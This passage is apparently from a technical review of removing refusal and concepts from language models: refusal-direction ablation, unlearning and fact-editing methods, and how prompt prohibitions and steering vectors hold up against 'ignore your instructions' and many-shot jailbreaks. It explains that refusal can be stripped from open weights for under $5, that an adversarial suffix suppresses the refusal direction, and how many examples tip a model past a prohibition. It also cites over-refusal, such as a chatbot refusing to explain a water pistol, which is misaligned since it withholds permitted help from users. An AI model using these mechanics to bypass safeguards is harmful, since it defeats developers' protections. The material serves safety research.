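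Ablation separated the types of refusal more clearly. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. The size of the effect is uncertain, because removing the same direction in another test that pooled all types reversed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals. Removing a direction common to all types reversed 69.5% to 87.1%, so the types share a large component. Sparse autoencoders also found a core of features common to many types, and others specific to one style or subject.

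A developer might want to remove only the mistaken refusals, such as a children's chatbot declining to explain a water pistol, but that may be harder than removing refusal altogether. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that accounting for 80% of the variation in activations took substantially more dimensions for wrongly refused requests than for correctly refused ones, so ablating one or two directions could easily miss part of the behaviour.

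### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the earlier position, but those for accepted requests at the later one. They also found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

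To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, the team added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". A harmful request normally calls for a refusal, but here it calls for "Certainly", so a direction that only made the model more likely to refuse would not produce that answer. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

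Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal either. Removing the refusal behaviour therefore left the model's representation of harmfulness largely intact.

### Reasoning models

The early experiments used models that start their reply at once, so the decision to refuse had to come before the first word. Reasoning models first write out a chain of thought, and the decision can come at any point in it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) sampled several chains of thought for each request and several answers for each chain. Fixing the chain made refusal much more predictable, and in GPT-OSS-20B the chain almost determined whether the model refused. In a Llama 8B model trained on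 DeepSeek-R1's outputs, opening sentences with nearly the same meaning sometimes led to opposite results.

Ablation still increased compliance in all four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested. On 24 requests that the models had always refused, average compliance on a scale from 0 to 1 rose to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and on which of two versions of the direction was removed. They consider ablation less reliable in these models than in models without reasoning. That comparison is loose, because Wollschläger and colleagues measured compliance of 53% to 80% in models without reasoning using a version of the same judge but different requests. The side effects differ more clearly. Scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, whereas the 2024 edits barely affected most tests, so removing the direction from these models also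 removes something they need for ordinary reasoning.

### A cheap edit and a fragile safeguard

Arditi and colleagues estimated that editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing, and they needed no examples of harmful answers. This is encouraging for developers who want to remove an unwanted behaviour, because the edit is cheap and can leave most other abilities almost unchanged. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its refusals for the same price, so a laboratory that publishes weights can't rely on a safeguard that depends on one direction.

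People without access to the weights may also be able to suppress the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues studied a jailbreak that adds a string of apparent nonsense to a request. In Qwen 1.8B, the string moved attention away from the request and reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests. Random strings of the same length did not. This was one string in one small model, but it suggests that a text-only attack can have much the same internal effect as ablating the direction.

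Refusal may be an unusually easy behaviour to remove. In a model that doesn't reason before replying, it depends largely on a decision at the start of the reply, while a topic such as guns can come up in any sentence. Removing refusal with one direction is therefore only weak evidence that removing one direction would keep a topic out of a model's outputs.

Developers could use the separate harmfulness signal to make the safeguard less fragile in two ways. *HARC* (2026) trains a model so that its harmfulness and refusal directions move together, which should make it harder to suppress refusal alone. Zhao and colleagues use the harmfulness signal as a detector. The detector was right on 75% of harmful requests to Qwen2 that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. A company that runs the model itself could use the detector to stop a response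 when the model fails to refuse.

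## Editing the weights: unlearning by training and by direct calculation

Refusal could be removed by targeting a single direction, but knowledge of a subject such as Harry Potter involves many associations spread over many layers. Developers remove it from the weights either by training the model further or by calculating new values for particular matrices. The calculation requires a theory of where the model stores the knowledge.

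### Gradient ascent

A language model learns by raising the probability it gives to each next token in its training text. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set $F$. For a prompt $x$ and its continuation $y$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$.

This objective has no minimum, because the logarithm of the probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blame this for what they call catastrophic collapse. The push on a token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so it is about ten times stronger at $p=0.001$ than at $p=0.9$. Training therefore pushes hardest on text the model has already forgotten, and those pushes change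 weights that the model uses for everything else.

When Zhang and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B forget 1% of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth step, and then the results got sharply worse. Adding a loss term for the retain set did not prevent this. Models trained this way tend to repeat words or write gibberish. A developer could stop training early, but the best stopping point followed no clear pattern.

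The name also overstates what the method does. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path rather than back along the path of the original training, and it leaves most of the underlying representations intact.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts DPO, the method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. NPO keeps only the worse reply, which here is the text to forget:

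$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The added 1 stops the loss from falling below zero. It also makes each example's gradient equal to the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight:

$$w=\frac{2\,\pi(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_0(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

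Suppose $\beta=1$ and the original model gave an answer a probability of 0.5. The weight starts at 1, then falls to 0.18 when the probability reaches 0.05 and to 0.02 when it reaches 0.005, so the updates shrink as the model forgets. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the model's weights away from their starting point at a steady rate, while under NPO the distance grows only logarithmically.

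They then compared each unlearned model's outputs on TOFU with those of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. A method passed if a statistical test found no significant difference at the 5% level. When 10% of the authors had to be forgotten, NPO plus a retain term was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. After tuning, it also passed at 50% and 90%. Passing does not prove that the two models are equivalent, and TOFU's newly taught facts may be unusually easy to remove.

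Surprisingly, raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as general ability. Increasing it further to 5 made forgetting worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The model then writes fluent sentences with the wrong names in them, much as a model never trained on the authors would.

### RMU: sending activations to a random point

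Gradient ascent and NPO train on the model's output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains on its activations instead. It picks a random unit vector $u$ and a length $c$, then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\|h(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\|h(x)-h_0(x)\|^2$$

where $R$ is the retain set, $h(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $h_0(x)$ is the original model's activation there, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the retain set. The first term sends every passage about the concept to the same meaningless point, so later layers have little to work with. The second term holds activations for other text in place. Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, this one has a definite target.

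RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. An early version of that paper obtained a meaningful direction by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject from those for "You are a novice at" it, and pushed the activations for hazardous text in that direction. This cut Zephyr 7B's accuracy on hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, not far above guessing. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports a drop from 63.7% to 28.8% with a random vector. MMLU scores fell by less than two points in both cases. The set-ups differ slightly, but the similar results suggest that the direction's meaning matters little.

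The length $c$ matters more. With $c=6.5$, Dang and colleagues found that RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr 7B and failed at layers 11 to 31. In the later layers, activations were already longer than 6.5, and training didn't bring them to the target. Their Adaptive RMU sets the target's length to a multiple (usually five) of the original activation's length. At layer 7, it reduced accuracy to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, though MMLU fell from 58.1% to 55.0%, slightly more than with ordinary RMU.

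*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods like RMU for disturbing all the features in an activation, whether or not they relate to the concept. But RMU is still a common starting point, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on both its original and adaptive versions.

### ELM: imitating a novice

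*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which, unlike gradient ascent and RMU, specifies what the model should write once the concept is gone. ELM uses the model's own predictions to estimate what it would predict if it lacked the concept, and takes that estimate as the training target.

For each passage in the forget set, ELM runs the original model three times: on the passage alone, after a sentence attributing it to an expert on the concept, and after a sentence attributing it to a novice. The target probability of the next token $t$ is proportional to

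$$P(t)\left(\frac{P(t\mid\text{novice})}{P(t\mid\text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose a passage reads "Harry's owl is called", and the model normally gives "Hedwig" a probability of 0.8 and "Archie" 0.2. After the expert sentence the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and after the novice sentence they are 0.1 and 0.9. With $\eta=1$, "Hedwig" gets $0.8\times 0.1/0.9\approx 0.09$ and "Archie" gets $0.2\times 0.9/0.1=1.8$. Rescaled to add up to 1, the target is about 5% for "Hedwig" and 95% for "Archie".

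ELM then trains LoRA adapters on the early layers so that the model matches this target on the forget set and its original predictions on the retain set. For small models, a third loss term trains the model on continuations generated from the target distribution, to keep its writing fluent. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters did as well without this term.

On Zephyr 7B, ELM and RMU removed about the same amount of hazardous knowledge. Judged by perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for a separate language model to predict, ELM's output on the erased subjects was more natural, scoring 10.9 against RMU's 24.8. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM cut biology accuracy from 71.3% to 32.2%, while RMU cut it only to 46.2% and lowered the MMLU score more. RMU's output had the lower perplexity on Llama, but that is weak evidence of quality, since repetitive text is also easy to predict.

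### MEMIT and AlphaEdit: rewriting facts

Fact editing replaces training with a calculation. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Harry Potter", "has an owl called" and "Hedwig". In this view, the output matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block works as a lookup table. A key vector $k$ encodes the subject and relation, and $Wk$ gives a value vector $v$ that encodes the object. To change the fact, an editor changes $W$ so that the same key produces a different value.

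The simplest formula, from a method called ROME, changes one fact at a time:

$$\Delta=\frac{(v_1-Wk_1)\,k_1^{\mathsf T}}{k_1^{\mathsf T}k_1}$$

Adding $\Delta$ to $W$ makes the key $k_1$ produce exactly the new value $v_1$. But other facts use the same matrix. If $k_1=(1,0)$ and another fact has the key $k_0=(0.6,0.8)$, their dot product is 0.6, so the other fact's value shifts by 60% of the change to the first fact's value.

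MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, edits many facts at once and tries to limit this interference. As *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) sets out the steps, MEMIT first finds several layers that store facts. For each fact, it calculates a small vector that makes the new object more likely, then spreads these changes over the layers. Let the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ be the keys and new values of the facts to edit, and those of $K_0$ the keys of facts to preserve. The update to each layer is

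$$\Delta=(V_1-WK_1)\,K_1^{\mathsf T}\,(K_0K_0^{\mathsf T}+K_1K_1^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$$

The first bracket is the change the edit needs to make, and the $K_0$ term discourages changes along the preserved keys. Researchers can't list everything a model knows, so they usually estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts.

This is still a compromise between old facts and new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, remove the compromise by multiplying the update by a matrix $P$ chosen so that $PK_0=0$. For the preserved facts,

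$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

so their values stay the same however large $\Delta$ is. In the example, $P$ turns $k_1$ into $(0.64,-0.48)$, which is at right angles to $k_0$. An update built on this vector can change the first fact and leave the second alone.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit made the new object more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the model's score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit. The guarantee covers only facts whose keys $K_0$ represents, and it is approximate even for those, because Fang and colleagues treat directions in which the preserved keys vary very little as if the keys didn't vary in them at all.

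Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same results on the original models. Performance held for up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000, and large-scale editing also harmed general abilities and refusals. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer model families, which they attribute to assumptions about a model's architecture that no longer hold.

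### Why a concept is not a list of facts

Even a perfect fact editor would be awkward to use on a concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that to remove uranium, someone would have to list and edit every relation involving uranium encoded in the model. Each fact also needs editing in both directions. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* gives the example of "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple", which the editor must process separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". Similarly, if someone edited only the name of Harry Potter's owl, the model could still output that Hedwig belongs to Harry.

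The damage also accumulates over repeated edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, got steadily worse at recalling neighbouring facts over 2,000 MEMIT edits. Fact editing is also designed to replace the object of a fact with a new one. That suits corrections, but a developer who wants a model to know nothing about guns has no replacement facts to supply.

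### PISCES: editing features inside the weights

PISCES, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, edits features instead of facts. It changes the stored vectors that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

The number $a_i$ depends on the input, while $v_i$ is part of the weights. A single $v_i$ often mixes several concepts, so deleting it would remove too much. PISCES uses an SAE to take the vector apart:

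1. **List the words.** The developer picks two to five tokens for the concept, such as "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" for Greek culture. Software adds variants in spelling, capitalisation and language.
2. **Find the features.** Multiplying an SAE feature's direction by the model's final matrix shows which tokens that feature makes more or less likely. This is its *vocabulary projection*. PISCES keeps features with more than four of the listed tokens near either end of the ranking.
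3. **Check them.** A person rejects mixed features, such as one that ranks "Greece" alongside "Italians", "austria" and "Egyptians". This usually takes less than a minute. The method also drops any feature whose removal lowers MMLU noticeably.
4. **Choose the vectors.** The SAE's encoder gives each stored vector $v_i$ a strength $m_f^i$ on each chosen feature $f$. If $\hat m_f$ is the highest strength for that feature, PISCES edits the vectors with $m_f^i\ge\tau\hat m_f$, where $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1.
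5. **Edit and write back.** PISCES replaces $m_f^i$ with $-\mu\hat m_f$, where $\mu$ sets the strength, and leaves the vector's other features alone. The SAE's decoder converts the result back into a vector, which replaces $v_i$ in the model.

Suppose the highest strength on a Hogwarts feature is 4. With $\tau=0.5$, PISCES edits every vector with a strength of at least 2, and with $\mu=10$ it sets each of those strengths to $-40$. A question about Harry's school may still activate the same vectors, but they now push the output away from "Hogwarts". If a vector normally has a negative $a_i$ in text about the concept, PISCES reverses the sign of the edit, because the edit would otherwise promote the concept.

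The finished model needs no SAE and runs at its usual speed. However, PISCES can remove only what the SAE has captured as a feature, and it leaves the attention blocks unchanged. EMBER, a 2026 method from Suslik and colleagues, targets the token embeddings instead.

### Five methods on eleven concepts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared five methods on Harry Potter and ten other concepts, including guns, golf and uranium. All figures are percentages of the original model's score. AlpacaEval measures coherence.

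| Model and method | Accuracy on the concept (lower is better) | Similar topics | MMLU | AlpacaEval | Accuracy after relearning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B: MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B: AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 76.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B: ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B: RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 79.4 |
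| Gemma 2 2B: PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 100.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 102.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.4 |

PISCES had the lowest accuracy on the concept in both models, but not by a meaningful margin. On Gemma, the 95% confidence intervals for PISCES, ELM and MEMIT overlap almost completely. On Llama, RMU matched PISCES on everything except relearning, where they differed by nearly 28 points, well outside the margin of error.

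Gemma relearned the concept to about the same level after MEMIT and PISCES, 52.1% and 51.5%, but MEMIT did more damage to the model's other abilities. The model kept only 38% of its accuracy on similar topics after MEMIT, against 84% after PISCES. It also kept only 57% of its MMLU score. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 46.3% for the original Gemma 2 2B, and 57% of that is about 26%, so MEMIT may have left the model close to the 25% expected from random guessing. A model in that state may struggle to relearn anything, so the similar relearning scores may not mean that the two methods are equally durable. The Llama results fit this explanation, since MEMIT did less damage to MMLU there and the model relearned the concept completely.

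The averages also conceal large differences between concepts. PISCES gave these results on Gemma:

| Concept | Features edited | Accuracy on the concept | Similar topics | MMLU | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 5 | 4.5 | 78.5 | 97.3 | 31.8 |
| Golf | 9 | 3.8 | 85.3 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Gun | 17 | 8.0 | 64.5 | 84.9 | 52.0 |
| Cannabis | 13 | 20.5 | 62.5 | 96.0 | 29.4 |
| Uranium | 7 | 36.8 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 42.1 |

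For the children's chatbot, the gun result is less encouraging than the average. The model lost most of its knowledge of guns, but also more than a third of its accuracy on similar topics and 15% of its MMLU score. It kept much of its knowledge of uranium, however, because the SAE had features for nuclear subjects in general but none for uranium itself.

The edited models also failed in different ways. The original Gemma and the MEMIT version both gave "Lucius" when asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father. The PISCES version gave "Lionel", while the ELM and RMU versions responded as if the question were a joke or a riddle. The PISCES version described the pocket of a pool table when asked which area of a golf course contains the cup. A fluent wrong answer reads better than nonsense, but a user is less likely to notice that anything is missing.

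The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the training methods. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used each concept's Wikipedia article as the forget set, whereas Gandikota and colleagues removed Harry Potter with ELM by training on 3,000 passages from the novels. Training on more text might have narrowed the gap.

### CRISP and newer methods

CRISP also uses SAE features but changes the weights by training. It selects features that are active more often, and much more strongly, on text about the concept than on harmless text from the same field. It then trains a LoRA adapter to weaken those features on the concept's text while preserving activations on the harmless text. Unlike PISCES, it doesn't require anyone to inspect the features, and it is designed to suppress them only where the concept comes up.

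Ashuach and colleagues tested it on hazardous biology with Llama 3.1 8B. They measured damage nearby with school and college biology questions, and rated the model's writing about biology from 0 to 2:

| Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
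| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

On Gemma 2 2B, RMU removed slightly more hazardous knowledge than CRISP, but it also removed more ordinary biology knowledge. After RMU, the model scored 27.8% on hazardous knowledge and 48.8% on ordinary biology, compared with 29.7% and 54.5% after CRISP.

One of the stronger recent methods for unlearning behaviours is REPO, from Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. It uses pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompt. A small network learns to classify each token's activation as coming from toxic or harmless text, while the language model learns to make the two kinds of activation indistinguishable. A second term keeps the model's predictions on the harmless text close to the original model's. In GPT-2 Small, average toxicity on the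 prompts' toxic side fell to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO and 0.153 for RMU. However, GPT-2 Small is a very small model, and REPO needs a harmless counterpart for every unwanted text, which is easier to write for insults than for facts.

Very narrow concepts, such as one person's private details, are a problem for any method that relies on ordinary SAE features. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) explain in *Neuralyzing the Trace* that SAE training rewards features in proportion to how much of the variation in activations they account for. In a Qwen model trained on TOFU, the three main background directions carried about 329 times as much variation as the three main directions left in the forget-set activations after the background was removed. Giving one author a separate feature therefore improves the training objective very little. They instead train the SAE to find what different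 phrasings of the same facts have in common, and their method performs about as well as RMU on TOFU. It steers activations rather than editing weights, but the same kind of SAE might give a weight editor better features.

These results don't establish which method is best, because the PISCES, CRISP and REPO experiments use different concepts, models and tests. All three include RMU, but none compares the three new methods. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that none of the families of methods it reviewed, which include gradient ascent and localised editing, produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the data.

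### What the editor chooses

| Choice | Bad choice | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | Too broad | Accuracy on similar topics falls |
| Forget set | Too narrow | The model still answers questions the set didn't cover |
| Retain set | Too close to the forget set | Accuracy on the concept stays high |
| Layer (RMU) | Activations there are already longer than $c$ | Almost nothing changes |
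| Strength ($c$ in RMU, $\mu$ in PISCES) | Too high | General scores fall, or the writing breaks down |
| Threshold ($\tau$ in PISCES) | Too low | Similar topics and coherence suffer |
| Threshold ($\tau$ in PISCES) | Too high | Knowledge of the concept survives |
| Features (PISCES) | Broader than the concept, or too many | The concept survives, or MMLU falls |

*The WMDP Benchmark* prepared retain sets on harmless biology and computing but used general Wikipedia text instead, because text too similar to the forget set taught the model the hazardous material again. This choice leaves the nearest harmless topics without direct protection.

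A low threshold causes damage in PISCES because the SAE never reconstructs a vector perfectly. Each edit adds a small error, and the errors accumulate as PISCES edits more vectors. Across the eleven concepts, MMLU scores tended to be lower when PISCES used more features (a correlation of $-0.64$), and accuracy on the concept tended to be lower when the features matched it more closely ($-0.72$).

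Good settings have to be found by search because the formulas don't provide them. For each concept, model and method, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings, with $\mu$ between 4 and 50 and $\tau$ between 0.2 and 0.95 for PISCES. They kept the combination with the best harmonic mean of efficacy, specificity and coherence on separate validation questions. They didn't consider relearning when choosing settings, so a developer who plans to publish the weights should add a retraining test to the search.

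Searching this widely with PISCES is practical if a suitable SAE already exists. One PISCES edit to Gemma takes about $5\times10^{14}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $2.8\times10^{15}$ for RMU. Editing ten concepts takes hardly any more operations with PISCES, because the vocabulary projections are calculated only once, but ten times as many with RMU. These figures exclude the computation needed to train the SAE.

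## How each method holds up to rewording and jailbreaks

A prohibition, a steering vector and a weight edit may all keep a concept out of the answers to plain questions, but hold up differently when a user keeps trying. Wu and colleagues made the closest direct comparison of prohibitions and steering, using Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Prohibitions worked better when users simply asked for the concept, while steering generally worked better when users told the model to ignore its instructions.

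### How RePS trains a steering vector

Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), learns a vector from 72 pairs of responses per concept. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction $x$, but $y_c$ works the concept in and $y$ leaves it out. When the vector is added to the activations, the model should prefer $y_c$. When one-sided ablation removes the vector's direction, it should prefer $y$. RePS measures the two preferences as

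$$\Delta_{\text{add}}=\frac{\beta_1}{|y_c|}\log p_{\text{add}}(y_c\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\text{add}}(y\mid x)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{remove}}=\frac{\beta_2}{|y|}\log p_{\text{remove}}(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_c|}\log p_{\text{remove}}(y_c\mid x)$$

and training reduces $-\log\sigma(\Delta_{\text{add}})-\log\sigma(\Delta_{\text{remove}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Dividing by the number of tokens, $|y|$ or $|y_c|$, keeps long responses from losing merely because they are long. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are at least 1, and they grow when the unsteered model finds the preferred response much less likely than the other one.

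Unlike DPO, RePS doesn't compare the model with its original version. Wu and colleagues left this out because the original model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, so keeping the steered model close to it would work against the steering.

Although training uses ablation, the suppression tests used plain subtraction at one layer.

### Asking for the concept, and telling the model to ignore its rules

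In the simpler test, the user's instructions asked for the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote a prohibition for each concept, and the team put it before the user's message. On the suppression score, which runs from 0 to 2, the 27B model got 1.258 with the prohibition and 1.031 with steering. Prohibitions also suppressed the concept better in the three smaller models, with scores of about 1.3 to 1.45, while steering never scored above 1.205.

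The harder test used 20 rules about the form of a response, such as writing only in capital letters, adding hashtags or answering only in Spanish. The concept to keep out was therefore a behaviour, and simple programs could check for it. The user's message asked for the behaviour and told the model to ignore any instruction against it. Wu and colleagues also ran the same rules without the attack, which makes it possible to separate its effect from that of the rules themselves:

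| Model | Prohibition, no attack | Prohibition, attack | Steering, no attack | Steering, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.843 | 0.774 | 1.039 | 0.808 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.924 | 0.561 | 1.124 | 0.952 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.769 | 0.427 | 1.104 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.774 | 0.275 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

Prohibitions did worse under attack as the models got larger. Wu and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at following instructions, including an instruction to ignore the others. In the 27B model, the attack lowered the prohibition's score by nearly two thirds and steering's by about a quarter. In the 2B model, it lowered steering's score more than the prohibition's.

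However, steering was already ahead on these rules before any attack, so the reversal between the two tests is partly due to the kind of concept. A developer who wants to keep out a topic such as guns can't assume that steering would lead by as much. Steering worked well against emojis, exclamation marks and particular languages, which are far from the model's usual style, but less well against the passive voice and the past tense. In one example, a user asked in capitals for instructions on wrapping a present. The steered model's reply began with a promise to use all capital letters but continued in ordinary ones.

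The choice of layer could also reverse the result. For the 2B and 9B models, the table gives steering scores at the earlier of two layers. At the later layer, steering scored 0.557 and 0.518 under attack, lower than the prohibition for both models.

The attack is also better suited to defeating a prohibition than to defeating steering, because it tells the model to ignore its instructions, and a steering vector isn't an instruction. Someone who knew about the vector might instead describe the concept in terms that the vector doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues didn't test attacks designed against steering.

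### Many examples in one prompt

Wu and colleagues also tried a *many-shot* jailbreak, which fills the prompt with questions and answers that break the rule, so that the model continues the pattern. They used up to 200 examples on Gemma 3 12B. As the prompt grew, steering did much better than a prohibition placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it.

A developer who controls the prompt can therefore get similar protection against this attack without access to the activations. But when the prohibition comes after the user's message, the model is prone to revealing parts of it in the response. The best position also evidently depends on the attack, since in the earlier test the 27B model scored only 0.135 with the prohibition after the message and 0.275 with it before. The attack text in that test told the model to ignore the instructions that followed,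 which may explain the difference.

These experiments leave out weight edits. Wu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to add concepts but tested only steering vectors for suppression. They tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models, which may have had more training in whose instructions to follow.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), Bao, Li and colleagues ran the reverse test, using prompts and steering vectors to put a concept *into* responses when the user asked to leave it out. Prompting was again the easiest to override, and vectors applied to every token were the hardest. But those vectors severely damaged other abilities. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 97.0% on a short mathematics test without steering, 93.4% with a steering prompt and 6.9% with the most robust kind of vector. Steering only four tokens of the prompt left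 the score at 79.2%. Weakening the vectors applied to every token preserved more of the model's ability but made them easier to override.

### Why a long context wears a prohibition down

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an explanation of why many-shot jailbreaks work. They treat a model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that its next response should show a certain behaviour ($c$) or that it should not ($c'$). Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after a context $x$, and taking logarithms turns the rule into a sum:

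$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the model's inclination toward the behaviour before it reads the context. The second is the evidence in the context, which grows with each example of the behaviour. In earlier experiments, each example added less evidence than the one before, so Bigelow and colleagues write the evidence from $N$ examples as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

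Steering enters the same sum. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, the log-odds of a concept are a linear function of the activation, so adding $m$ copies of the concept's vector adds $m$ times a constant $a$. With $b$ for the initial inclination, the full model is

$$\log\text{-odds}=am+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when this sum passes zero, which happens at

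$$N^*=\left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In an invented example with $b=-5$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the tipping point without steering is $5^2=25$ examples. Subtracting one copy of the vector ($m=-1$) moves it to $7^2=49$, and subtracting two moves it to $9^2=81$. After 100 examples, the log-odds are $-5+10=5$ without steering, or a probability of about 99%. With two copies subtracted, they are $-9+10=1$, or about 73%. The attack therefore needs more examples under steering but can still succeed.

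A prohibition fits into the sum in a similar way, as a single, fixed piece of evidence against the behaviour, though Bigelow and colleagues didn't test one. If it lowered the log-odds by 3, the tipping point in the example would move from 25 to 64. Each example the user adds still raises the log-odds, so enough examples eventually outweigh the prohibition. The logistic curve also makes the change look sudden. A developer might see almost no violations with five examples, then ten, and conclude that the prohibition holds, when the tipping point is only a little further on.

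The formula predicted the behavior of real models well. Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, after up to 128 earlier answers consistent with one of five personalities or outlooks, such as narcissism. On data left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for tipping points. They also tested Qwen and Gemma models of similar size.

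These were yes-or-no questions, which are much simpler than keeping guns out of a conversation. The formula holds only for moderate steering, because very strong steering pushes activations outside the range where the effect is linear. Steering also had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini. The formula gives the same total regardless of the context's order, so it can't explain why Wu and colleagues' prohibitions withstood the many-shot attack better when they came last. Ablation might resist a long context better than subtraction, because it removes however much of the direction the examples have built up, but Bigelow and colleagues only added and subtracted vectors.

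### Steering against weight edits

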